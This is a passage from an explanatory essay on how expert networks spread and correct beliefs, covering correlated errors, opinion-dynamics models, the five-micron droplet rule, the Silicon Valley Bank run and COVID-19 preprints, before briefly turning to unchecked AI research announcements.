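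An email group whose members post their data and calculations is therefore much less prone to cascades than these models suggest, because the models assume that people see only one another's choices. Anyone on the chain could check Mecher's estimates from the cruise ship. A reply of only "I agree, very worrying" gives the sender's conclusion but none of the evidence behind it.

### Why 20 experts can count as two

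Experts can make the same mistake without copying one another. Twenty experts in different countries could separately have relied on the early Hubei counts, which missed mild cases, and all arrived at a death rate that was too high.

Statisticians measure the overlap with the correlation between people's errors, *r*. It is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. Averaging *n* unrelated estimates divides the typical squared error by *n*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging multiplies the squared error by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* instead. The group is then only as good as this number of independent people:

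effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 20 experts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 20 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit for any number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a small overlap tightly limits what a group can know. With a correlation of 0.5, adding a 21st expert of the same kind raises the effective number of experts from 1.905 to 1.909. Adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.9, but only if the group gives her view the weight it deserves, about a third of the total. In a simple average of all 21 views, she raises it only to about 2.1.

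The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair overlaps to the same degree, which is never quite true. A larger problem is that nobody knows the correlation during a crisis, because measuring it requires a record of the same people's past errors on similar questions, and no such record exists for a new disease. But a decision-maker can ask 20 experts where each got the figure.

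### When everyone trusts the same person

Members of a network usually talk for weeks and adjust their views as they go, whereas people in a cascade speak only once. *Reaching a Consensus* (DeGroot, 1974) gives a simple model of this longer exchange. Each member starts with an estimate and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of her own estimate and those of the people she listens to. The weights represent trust and stay fixed. The group converges on a single number as long as everyone can influence everyone else, at least through intermediaries, and members give some weight to their own views. That number is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and a member's weight in it is her influence.

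Suppose a group has one hub, a famous epidemiologist, and four ordinary members. In each round, each ordinary member revises her estimate by giving half the weight to her own view and half to the hub's. The hub gives half the weight to his own view and divides the rest equally among the others. At first, he thinks the disease kills 3% of those infected, and the other four think it kills 1%. After one round, everyone says 2%, and the estimates stop changing. The simple average of the five starting estimates is 1.4%. If the group had 1,000 ordinary members who all started at 1%, it would still settle on 2%, because the hub's influence stays at one half however many people join.

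*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows when a large group of this kind finds the truth. If the starting estimates are independent and right on average, the group's final answer gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the group grows, provided that the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. If one member keeps a fixed share of the influence, that member's error still affects the final answer however large the group becomes. With one hub and 99 other members, trusting one another as in the example, the final answer is only about as accurate as an average of four people's estimates. A small clique that everyone listens to reduces accuracy in the same way as a single hub.

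The members double count opinions. After the first round, half of each ordinary member's view comes from the hub, and when the hub hears that they have moved towards him, he treats it as new support. A careful reasoner would subtract her own earlier influence from what she hears, but she would need to know who had talked to whom. People on a busy email thread rarely know this, and those who also chat privately are even less likely to.

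A hub is still useful if he knows much more than everyone else. But in DeGroot's model, his influence depends on how much people trust him and how much others trust those people, which need not match what he knows about the current question. An expert on influenza may deserve half the weight in the group's opinion on influenza, but get the same weight on a coronavirus even if he knows less about it.

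### When sharing less helps

Sharing all data as quickly as possible can backfire. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, simulates researchers who choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each researcher starts with a hunch about which is better. Those who favour the new treatment try it on patients and share the results with their contacts, and everyone updates correctly on the results they see. Researchers who favour the old treatment can learn about the new one only from their contacts' results.

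The group fails if everyone gives up on the new treatment, because nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. When every researcher hears from every other, a run of bad luck in early trials can lead them all to abandon it. If they stand in a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, the bad results spread slowly, and someone on the far side may keep testing long enough to get better ones. Zollman found that the ring settled on the better treatment more often than the fully connected group, but took longer. This problem differs from a cascade because the researchers share all their results with their contacts.

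Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model under a much wider range of conditions and found that the advantage of less connected networks mostly disappears. It appears when the problem is hard, meaning the group is small, each round produces few results and the new treatment is barely better than the old. With more people, more data or a larger difference between the treatments, both kinds of network nearly always find the better treatment, and the fully connected one finds it sooner.

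Doctors who try drugs in the first weeks of an outbreak may well be in that narrow range, with few patients and modest effects. Even so, the result supports pursuing several lines of research more than it supports secrecy. A central body could get the same benefit without the delay by assigning different trials to different hospitals. The model is also less relevant to whether a disease is spreading, because cases keep appearing whatever experts believe. A group that wrongly dismisses an outbreak will get more evidence without looking for it.

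### What happens when real people copy

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model almost exactly as written. An experimenter secretly chose one of two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Six people took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought had been chosen. Correct guesses earned money. A single draw was right two-thirds of the time, so in theory a fifth of cascades should be wrong. In the main version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

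People copy less than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type and found that people typically went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong were at least two to one. Anything better than even odds would have justified doing so. This reluctance to copy costs them money, but it gives the people after them more evidence, so real groups may be somewhat less likely to settle on a wrong belief than perfectly rational ones.

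Most questions in a crisis call for a numerical estimate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. In groups of 12, they answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers and some saw neither. When students saw the average or the individual answers, their estimates converged, but the group's answer did not reliably improve. As the range of estimates narrowed, the truth more often fell near its edge or outside it. These students also became more confident.

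Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. In each group of 40, people gave one answer alone and then revised it twice. In the decentralised groups, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their average answer, and the group's average became more accurate. In the centralised groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person. The average in those groups became more accurate when that person's answer was on the same side of it as the truth, and less accurate when it wasn't, much as one would expect from DeGroot's model.

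A made-up example shows how the Zurich and online results, which seem to conflict, can both happen. Four people guess 90, 94, 110 and 186 when the truth is 100, for an average of 120. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 105, 107, 115 and 153. The average is still 120, but now every guess is too high, and someone who hears them would think 100 very unlikely. If instead the people with good guesses barely move and the person who guessed 186 moves a long way, the guesses become 92, 96, 110 and 142. They are again closer together, but their average has fallen to 110, which halves the error.

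Becker and colleagues found a pattern like the second set of moves. People whose first guesses were less accurate tended to revise them more, so the more accurate people had more influence without anyone having to identify them. The online groups also lost diversity, which was the main concern in Zurich, but a group's average can improve even as its guesses become less diverse. How error is measured probably matters too. Lorenz's team used a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very high guesses, whereas an ordinary average improves a lot when those guesses come down.

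Accurate people may be less likely to keep to their own judgments in a real crisis. Someone guessing how many sweets are in a jar has some sense of how good her guess is. Experts on a new virus may have much less, and status or a forceful manner may decide who gives way. None of these experiments lasted weeks or let people argue about their reasons, as members of an email group mostly do. Still, they suggest that growing agreement in a group is poor evidence that it is getting closer to the truth, since the guesses in Zurich converged too.

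### How a wrong number lasted for decades

Infection-control guidelines long divided the particles that people breathe out into two kinds. According to NHS Scotland's *TBP definitions guidance changes* (2026), those wider than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) were "droplets", which landed on someone's eyes, nose or mouth within two metres. Smaller ones were "airborne" and could drift further and enter the lungs. If hospitals thought a disease spread by droplets, they relied on distance, hand-washing and surgical masks. An airborne disease called for close-fitting respirators and good ventilation.

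The five-micron boundary is wrong as a guide to which particles stay in the air. In still air, a particle of that size takes about half an hour to fall from the height of someone's mouth. In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) traced citations back from guidelines by WHO and America's CDC, and often found no source for the figure. The citations that did give a source often led back to William Wells, who studied the spread of tuberculosis in the 1930s. But Wells's 1934 papers don't mention five microns, and he put the boundary at about 100 microns, where a particle has 8,000 times the volume of a five-micron one.

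Randall and colleagues think the smaller number came from research on how far particles travel into the lungs. Studies in the 1930s and 1940s found that only particles of about one to five microns reach the deepest parts, where tuberculosis takes hold. By the 1960s tuberculosis was the main disease that doctors accepted as airborne, and writers seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that floats. Randall's team inferred this origin, as they found no document in which anyone explicitly substituted one size for the other.

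Charles Chapin, an influential health officer in Rhode Island, had already prepared readers to accept it by arguing in a popular 1910 guide that diseases spread by close contact and hardly ever through the air. He worried that talk of bad air would distract people from hygiene. He and others drew on the work of the German researcher Carl Flügge but simplified it. Flügge had used the word "droplets" for particles of all sizes, and his team waited up to five hours for them to settle before collecting the sample plates. In a later experiment, a man gargled with harmless bacteria and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 metres away.

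Later authors could have looked up Wells's papers, and a few probably did, so this was not a textbook cascade. It is closer to the case of 20 experts whose opinions count as two, or even one. A doctor who found the same figure in a dozen guidelines would naturally have taken it as settled. Preprints can spread an unchecked figure in the same way within days. The error also survived because the advice based on it partly worked. Keeping away from a sick person reduces the risk whether the virus travels in large drops or in fine particles, which are most concentrated near the source, so ordinary experience did not expose the mistake.

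The mistake mattered in 2020. On 28 March, WHO declared on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. By then, infections among staff at hospitals in Wuhan had dropped sharply after the hospitals adopted full airborne precautions, though other precautions may have contributed. In July, 239 scientists wrote to public health agencies about airborne spread. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) records that WHO then conceded that airborne spread was possible, began recommending ventilation in November, and acknowledged on 30 April 2021 that transmission through fine particles was important. WHO first stated this clearly on its website, using the word "airborne", in December 2021. The CDC posted an acceptance of airborne spread in September 2020, removed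 it three days later, and acknowledged the importance of inhaled particles in May 2021.

The scientists who wrote to the agencies were also an informal expert network, and they were about ten months ahead of WHO's acknowledgement. They came mostly from fields outside infection control, such as aerosol physics and building ventilation, so they had not learned the five-micron rule from the same guidelines. According to Jimenez and colleagues, several of whom had pressed WHO to change its position, the agencies dismissed the scientists' evidence as weak and kept aerosol scientists off key committees. Critics have similarly accused Britain's SAGE of groupthink.

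Public health bodies also had reasons for caution other than a mistaken number. May Chu, an epidemiologist quoted in Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), said that WHO tends to be conservative to avoid issuing advice that later proves wrong. Respirators were scarce in early 2020, and a hospital that treats every case as airborne needs many of them. NHS Scotland adds that respirators filter particles better than surgical masks by design, but studies of hospital staff have not clearly shown that they prevent more infections. The trials are hard to interpret because many staff find respirators uncomfortable and wear them badly, and because staff also catch infections at home. In 2026, after abandoning the old categories, NHS Scotland still decided against using respirators for every respiratory infection.

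NHS Scotland also defends not having changed its manual sooner. It points out that 61% of the air-sampling studies it used to work out how germs get into the air appeared after 2019, and that a rewrite requires consultation that nobody had time for in a pandemic. Those are fair reasons for not rewriting the manual in April 2020, but poor ones for calling the rival view misinformation, as WHO did. NHS Scotland describes the new evidence as limited but stronger than the evidence behind the old definitions. The agencies had asked for strong proof that the virus was airborne while accepting the droplet rule with almost no proof, because the rule was already in the guidelines.

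Jimenez and colleagues also suggest less flattering motives, including the cost of ventilation, fear of causing panic and a wish to save face. They quote a government adviser who privately asked for an approach that would let officials save face, but one anonymous remark isn't enough to establish how common that motive was. No one can say how much sooner WHO would have changed its advice if the guidelines had used the right number, since shortages and worries about panic would have remained.

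The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* concluded that Britain's first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne transmission. It recommended that future guidance treat every plausible route as possible until evidence rules it out. Clive Beggs, a bioengineer who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, proposed moving the boundary between droplets and aerosols to 100 microns. In 2026, NHS Scotland replaced the boundary with a single category, "air transmission". WHO had adopted similar language in 2024.

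### When a shared fear makes itself true

Beliefs about a bank can change what happens to it, unlike doctors' beliefs about droplets, which had no effect on how droplets move. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from shareholders. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and by the following morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

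Many of those customers knew one another or shared the same investors. Venture capital firms, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, advised the companies they had backed to move their money, and founders passed the advice on in private chats and emails. More than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 limit for government insurance, so a start-up that kept its payroll there could lose a lot of money if it withdrew too late. Greg Becker, the chief executive, asked clients to stay calm, but many took the request as a reason to worry.

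The fear was well founded. At the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, nearly as much as its capital of about $16 billion. The bank could survive only if customers left their money alone while the bonds matured. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers for taking these risks and its own supervisors for responding too slowly. It also said that social media and a closely connected group of depositors had made the run faster.

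A bank run differs from an information cascade because each withdrawal weakens the bank, using up cash that the next customer might need. In the doctors' case, the thousandth yes has no effect on the disease and gives the next doctor no new information. Double counting also matters less in a bank run. A founder who got the same warning from five investors, all of whom had heard it from one person, had only one opinion about the bank's finances, but she also had good evidence that the warning was spreading, which was reason enough to withdraw.

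This makes the network's accuracy almost impossible to judge. Anyone who wrote on the morning of 9 March that the bank would fail was right within about a day, but partly because people passed on such messages. Other banks had also lost heavily on bonds, and most of them survived. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) found in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* that banks discussed more on Twitter before the run lost more of their market value during it. Researchers can count public tweets, but for private messages they have mostly leaks and participants' recollections. Nobody knows how many customers would have left after reading the bank's own announcement alone.

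On 12 March, after the bank had failed, the US government stopped the run by guaranteeing every deposit, including those above the insurance limit. Customers' money was now safe, so they no longer had any reason to care what other customers were doing, even though the guarantee offered no new evidence that the bank was sound.

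## How preprints spread sound and unsound findings in the pandemic

Journals typically take about six months to accept a life-science paper after it is submitted, and an epidemic may be over by then. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* reports that journals published 93% of the studies on SARS after the epidemic had ended. Preprints avoid most of this delay. Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018) found in *Preprints* that most of the Ebola and Zika preprints they could match to journal articles came out more than 100 days earlier. But fewer than 5% of the articles on those epidemics had a preprint. In 2020 scientists in many fields took up preprints at once, so both sound and unsound results could reach hospitals within days.

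### The path of a preprint

An author uploads a manuscript to a server such as bioRxiv, for biology, or medRxiv, for medicine. Screeners check that it is research, isn't plagiarised and poses no obvious danger to the public, but they don't judge whether its conclusions are right. Screening takes one to three days. The server then posts the paper and announces it on Twitter, where scientists and journalists can find it. The author can later replace it with a corrected version, send it to a journal or withdraw it, and officials may cite it at any stage.

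Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted more than 125,000 papers on COVID-19 from January to October 2020, of which 30,260 were preprints. Preprints made up about 35% of the papers at the end of April and 25% by the end of October, so they were a larger part of the literature early on, when less was known about the disease. The researchers then compared the 10,232 COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv with 34,271 on other subjects.

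| | COVID-19 preprints | Other preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Median length (bioRxiv only) | 3,965 words | 5,427 words |
| Median time to journal publication, for those published by the end of the study | 68 days | 116 days |
| Cited at least once | 57.9% | 21.5% |
| Mentioned in at least one news article | 28.7% | 1.0% |
| Received at least one comment on the server | 15.9% | 3.1% |

The shorter length suggests that authors posted work at an earlier stage, although a short paper can be sound. From mid-March both servers carried a banner asking the media not to report preprints as established fact, but reporters kept covering them heavily. Scientists and the public also favoured different papers. Only one of the ten preprints that researchers cited most also ranked in the top ten on Twitter, in the news or on blogs.

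Preprints reached officials too. Fraser and colleagues collected 81 policy documents on COVID-19 from WHO, the European disease control agency and the British parliament's science office. Of these, 52 cited at least one preprint, though preprints usually made up less than a fifth of their references. The researchers take this as a sign that preprints directly influenced policy, but officials may also have added citations to support decisions they had already made.

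### Early estimates of how fast the virus spread

The first COVID-19 preprint appeared on bioRxiv on 19 January 2020 and modelled how the virus spread, according to *Research methodology and characteristics of journal articles with original data*. Many others soon estimated the basic reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. An epidemic shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections.

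On 24 January a team led by Jonathan Read of Lancaster University posted an estimate that each infected person would infect 3.8 others on average, which alarmed many people on Twitter. Within days the team lowered the estimate to 3.1. This reduced the share of infections that precautions had to prevent to stop the epidemic growing from 74% to 68%, a smaller change than the alarm over the first figure might suggest. On 29 January Chinese researchers with access to patient records published a journal paper that estimated the number at 2.2, with a range from 1.4 to 3.9.

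Majumder and Mandl (2020), in *Early in the Epidemic*, compared preprint estimates of the virus's transmissibility with those that journals published later and found that the ranges overlapped. Public and media interest in transmissibility had peaked before the journal papers came out, so most people who looked for an answer in January would have found a preprint or nothing. Because the ranges were so wide, the overlap is only weak evidence that the preprint estimates were accurate. The preprints were still correct that the virus could spread quickly if nobody acted.

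*Early in the Epidemic* recommends judging preprints as a group instead of relying on any single one. That would have kept a reader from accepting the figure of 3.8. But many of the models used the same case counts from Wuhan, so treating their agreement as independent confirmation would have meant counting the same data more than once.

### Dexamethasone

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that suppresses the immune system. In March 2020, WHO and German guidelines advised against routinely giving steroids to COVID-19 patients, because experience with other illnesses suggested they could cause side effects such as secondary infections. The RECOVERY trial settled the question by randomly assigning patients in British hospitals to treatment groups. Between March and 8 June, it gave dexamethasone to 2,104 patients and only the usual care to 4,321.

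Peter Horby, one of the trial's chief investigators, first saw the result late on a Friday evening. He told Watson (2022) that "we had to try and break it", and statisticians spent the weekend checking the analysis for errors. The team announced the result on Tuesday 16 June in the RECOVERY Trial's *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVid-19 thERapY* (2020). The main figures hardly changed in the final paper by Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021). They are rate ratios, so 0.65 means patients on the drug died at 65% of the rate of the others.

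| Patients' breathing support | Announced 16 June 2020 | Final paper, 25 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Oxygen only | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| None | 1.22 | 1.19 |

On the day of the announcement, the UK's chief medical officer sent doctors an alert telling them to consider the drug for hospital patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator (later summarised in a government bulletin, *Letters and drug alerts sent to healthcare professionals in May 2020*). This limit mattered because the drug did not help patients who could breathe unaided and may have harmed them.

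Official advice therefore changed before the preprint, *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2020), appeared on 22 June. The New England Journal of Medicine put a preliminary version of the paper online on 17 July, the date that Whitty and Collet-Fenson mistakenly give for the preprint. Peer reviewers had already approved that version, so waiting for them would have delayed the advice by a month, rather than the eight months implied by the final publication date.

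Some doctors preferred to wait, although a month is a long time in a pandemic. On 24 June, the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Should dexamethasone be used for COVID-19?* (2020) noted that local experts advised against widespread use until a journal had published the detailed data.

British doctors changed their practice a lot, but not immediately. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, examined records from 237 hospitals. Doctors gave steroids to 27.5% of patients on oxygen in the week before the announcement and to 75–80% in January 2021. Patients over 70 were less likely to get them, even after the researchers allowed for how ill they were. The gaps were larger internationally. *Implementation of Recommendations on the Use of Corticosteroids in Severe COVID-19*, which covers hospitals in an international database, found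 that 89% of severe cases in the Americas received steroids by the end of its study period, but only 17% in Africa. The result had long been public by then, so slow publication can't explain the difference.

The doctors who acted in June had little more than a press release, but they had good reasons to trust it. The trial was large and randomized, its plan was already public, and a result at least as strong as the one in ventilated patients would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000 if the treatment had no effect.

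### The claim about HIV

On 31 January 2020, researchers in Delhi posted a preprint about four short stretches in the new virus's spike protein, the part that attaches to human cells. They found similar stretches in proteins from HIV and thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence. Many readers took the preprint as evidence that someone had engineered the virus.

Two of the stretches were only six amino acids long. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a given run of six should turn up by chance about once in every 64 million (20⁶) positions. Public databases already held tens of billions of amino acids, enough for hundreds of chance matches. Matches were especially likely in HIV, because it mutates quickly and scientists have recorded a huge number of its variants.

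Other scientists, including Trevor Bedford, a Seattle researcher who studies how viruses evolve, quickly pointed out on Twitter and in the server's comments that the stretches matched many unrelated organisms. Most of the stretches also occurred in a related bat virus. The Delhi team withdrew the paper on 2 February, two days after posting it. A journal published a formal rebuttal less than two weeks later, which is very quick for a journal but much slower than the replies on Twitter.

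The claim had little support among scientists after that, but it had already spread widely outside science, as *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Postpandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) describes. By the end of 2020, it had appeared in 16,608 tweets and 102 news articles. That April, Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, told French interviewers that someone had put pieces of HIV into the virus. Nobody surveyed the same people before and after the withdrawal, so it isn't clear how many changed their minds.

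### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The most tweeted COVID-19 preprint of 2020 was a survey of Santa Clara County, California, which Stanford researchers posted on 17 April. They had tested 3,330 volunteers for antibodies, a sign of past infection, and found them in 50, or 1.5%. After adjusting for the county's demographics and test errors, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had caught the virus. Infections would then have been 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, which implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected.

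The estimate depended heavily on how often the test came back positive for people who had never had the virus. This happened in two of the 401 samples the researchers used to check it, or 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positives would be false. But two errors are too few to measure the rate precisely. It could plausibly have been as high as about 1.8%, and at 1.5% all 50 positives would be false.

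Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, published this objection on his blog two days after the preprint appeared, and others made it on Twitter. Critics also objected that the team had recruited volunteers through Facebook when tests were scarce, so people who suspected they had been ill had more reason to sign up.

At the end of April the Stanford team posted a revised version with data from thousands more check samples. These supported the error rate of 0.5%, which answered part of the first objection. The main estimate stayed at 2.8%, but its range widened to between 1.3% and 4.7%. The extra check samples could not correct any bias in who had volunteered. A later CDC survey, which used blood drawn from patients for other reasons in late April, put the figure for the San Francisco Bay Area at about 1%.

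The low death rate turned out to be less accurate than the claim that most infections had gone unnoticed. By the end of May, COVID-19 had killed more than 0.2% of New York City's population, so a death rate of 0.2% among infected people would have required more infections than the city had residents. Death rates vary with age and the quality of care, but New York did not differ enough from other places for the lowest estimates to be right.

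This correction changed beliefs less than the withdrawal of the HIV paper did, at least among scientists. The Stanford researchers stood by their main finding and published it in a journal in February 2021, and opponents of lockdowns kept arguing that the virus was much less deadly than officials believed. They could fairly point out that the survey was right on an important point, that confirmed cases missed most infections.

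### The ivermectin trial

On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his co-authors posted a preprint on the server Research Square about a trial of ivermectin, a drug against parasites. They reported two deaths among 200 patients who took ivermectin and 24 among 200 who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. If these figures were correct, ivermectin would have prevented more than 90% of deaths, far more than dexamethasone did.

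Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, read the preprint for a class assignment and noticed that parts of the introduction seemed to come from other texts. He then got into the password-protected data file and found that some patients had apparently died before the trial began. Nick Brown, a data analyst in Sweden, found dozens of patient records that looked like copies of others. Research Square withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, eight months after posting it.

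By then other researchers had included the trial in meta-analyses, which combine several trials' results into one estimate. A meta-analysis gives a trial more weight if it is large or records many deaths, so one striking result can shift the combined estimate even if the other trials found little. A team led by Andrew Bryant had estimated in June 2021 that ivermectin reduced deaths by 62%. Without the Elgazzar trial, the team's estimate fell to 49%, still a large benefit. Another team, led by Andrew Hill at the University of Liverpool, retracted its favourable analysis. After removing suspect trials and those with weak methods, Hill's team found no clear effect on survival.

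The error persisted after the Elgazzar preprint on ivermectin was withdrawn. Readers of a meta-analysis saw the pooled result and might never have heard of the preprint, and other poor trials still seemed to confirm its finding. Lawrence, Brown and their colleagues later argued that anyone who pools trials should ask for individual patient records, because summaries can hide copied data. Large randomized trials in 2022 found that ivermectin had no meaningful benefit for COVID-19 patients.

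Many patients and doctors still trusted ivermectin after the Elgazzar preprint was withdrawn. The CDC reported that American pharmacies filled about 88,000 prescriptions for the drug in the week ending 13 August 2021, a month after the withdrawal, compared with 3,600 in a typical week before the pandemic. That summer's surge of Delta cases would have raised demand anyway, but prescriptions had been far lower during the previous winter's surge, when the preprint was still online.

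### Papers that passed peer review

Peer-reviewed journals had similar failures, which suggests that a lack of peer review was not the main problem. On 22 May 2020, The Lancet published a study of about 96,000 patients that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to collect records from 671 hospitals on six continents. WHO paused its trial of the drug three days after the study was published. On 1 May, The New England Journal of Medicine had published another study that used Surgisphere data.

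Readers soon noticed that the Lancet paper counted more deaths in Australian hospitals than the country had recorded. On 28 May more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking where the data came from. WHO resumed its trial on 3 June. Both journals retracted their papers the next day, after Surgisphere refused to give its full records to independent auditors.

The reviewers missed the problem because they normally see only the manuscript, which can be convincing even when the data are fabricated. An April preprint supporting ivermectin had also used Surgisphere's figures, and officials in Peru cited it when they recommended the drug. The company's data therefore circulated both with and without peer review. Watson notes that The Lancet later changed how it peer-reviews papers based on large sets of hospital records.

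| Paper | Made public | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV preprint | 31 January 2020 | Withdrawn 2 February 2020 | 2 days |
| Santa Clara preprint | 17 April 2020 | Revised at the end of April 2020 | About 2 weeks |
| Surgisphere, The Lancet | 22 May 2020 | Retracted 4 June 2020 | 13 days |
| Surgisphere, New England Journal of Medicine | 1 May 2020 | Retracted 4 June 2020 | 34 days |
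| Ivermectin preprint | 13 November 2020 | Withdrawn 14 July 2021 | 8 months |

In all five cases, outside readers found the fault after publication. Their speed depended mostly on how much they could check. Anyone could compare the HIV sequences with a public database, and the Santa Clara researchers had printed the numbers that Gelman needed, but Lawrence had to get past a password to see the data. Attention also sped up the checking. Thousands of people were reading the Lancet paper within days because it had affected WHO's trial.

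### How much papers changed on the way to a journal

A few notorious papers can't show how reliable preprints were in general. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the versions that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The main conclusions changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes did not overturn the finding, and only one of the 184 abstracts contradicted its preprint version. By the end of April, though, journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints, and editors may have chosen the strongest first.

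Findings for clinical trials were similar over a longer period. Researchers who keep a running review of COVID-19 treatments followed 356 trials up to August 2021. Of these, 74 appeared first as preprints and then in journals, and few changed in any important way. The team also estimated the effects of eight treatments with and without the preprints that had not appeared in journals, and the direction of the effect differed in only two of 60 comparisons. In one of the two, ivermectin seemed to keep patients off ventilators only when the team included those preprints. Four of the 356 trials were retracted, three of which had appeared in journals.

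Other researchers found differences much more often, partly because they counted smaller ones. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 trials first posted as preprints in 2021. The preprint and journal versions differed in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 55% of cases, but the main conclusion changed in only two trials.

These comparisons leave out preprints that never reached a journal. In the running review, about a third of trial preprints were still unpublished after a year. Scimex's *Most COVID-19 trial preprints were eventually published* reports that small trials and those with a high risk of bias were less likely to be published. So the preprints a doctor found on a server in 2020 were probably somewhat worse than the comparisons suggest.

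A paper can be wrong even if reviewers changed nothing in it. If Surgisphere's Lancet study had first appeared as a preprint, the two versions might have matched perfectly. Still, the studies suggest that waiting for a journal would have given doctors little extra protection in most cases and would have kept many trial results from them for about six months.

Journalists seem to have become more wary of preprints. Alperin and colleagues tracked 92 news outlets and found that preprints made up 4.5% of the research they mentioned in January 2021 and 2.1% at the end of 2023. If the trend from before the pandemic had continued, the later figure would have been 3.5%. Coverage did not fall for preprints on arXiv, the server that physicists and computer scientists use and where most unreviewed AI papers appear.

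### Authors from other fields

Most people who wrote papers on COVID-19 had not recently published on epidemics. In *What we should learn from pandemic publishing*, Sikdar, Venturini and colleagues classified 1.3 million people who wrote papers on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, either in journals or on preprint servers. Only 7.7% had published anything on outbreaks or the epidemiology of infectious diseases in the five years before the pandemic. Another 52% had published only on other subjects, and 40% had published nothing. From January 2021, nearly two-thirds of the papers came from teams with no outbreak specialist.

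These figures understate how qualified the authors were. An intensive care doctor who had never written about epidemics counts as an outsider, even if her paper is about ventilators. Fraser and colleagues found that most preprint authors moved only to neighbouring subjects, for example from evolutionary biology to microbiology. Sikdar and colleagues also cite the record number of retractions in 2023 as a warning, but most came from a single publisher removing fake papers on all kinds of subjects.

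Even so, newcomers can repeat mistakes that specialists learned to avoid years ago, and their papers take up the time of the few people able to judge them. Sikdar and colleagues suggest that specialists were too busy with the pandemic to work with everyone who wanted to help. They recommend mixed teams of specialists and newcomers, and RECOVERY had one. Its chief investigators were Horby, who studied epidemics, and Martin Landray, who was known for very large trials in heart disease.

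Specialists also made errors in this period. The Santa Clara team included experienced epidemiologists, and a statistician explained what was wrong with their margin of error. A student and a data analyst exposed the problems in the ivermectin trial after experienced medical researchers had included it in their meta-analyses. Excluding outsiders would have prevented some bad papers, but it would also have excluded many of the people who found the errors.

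## How claims about AI spread before they are checked

AI researchers often announce a result before outsiders have checked it, as scientists did with pandemic preprints. The announcement may be a post on a company's website, a paper on arXiv, a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or a researcher's message on social media. In July 2026, two people announced on Twitter, a week apart, that well-known mathematical conjectures, one of them 153 years old, were false, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. On 1 August, OpenAI published a blog post about ten more results from a model it had not yet released.

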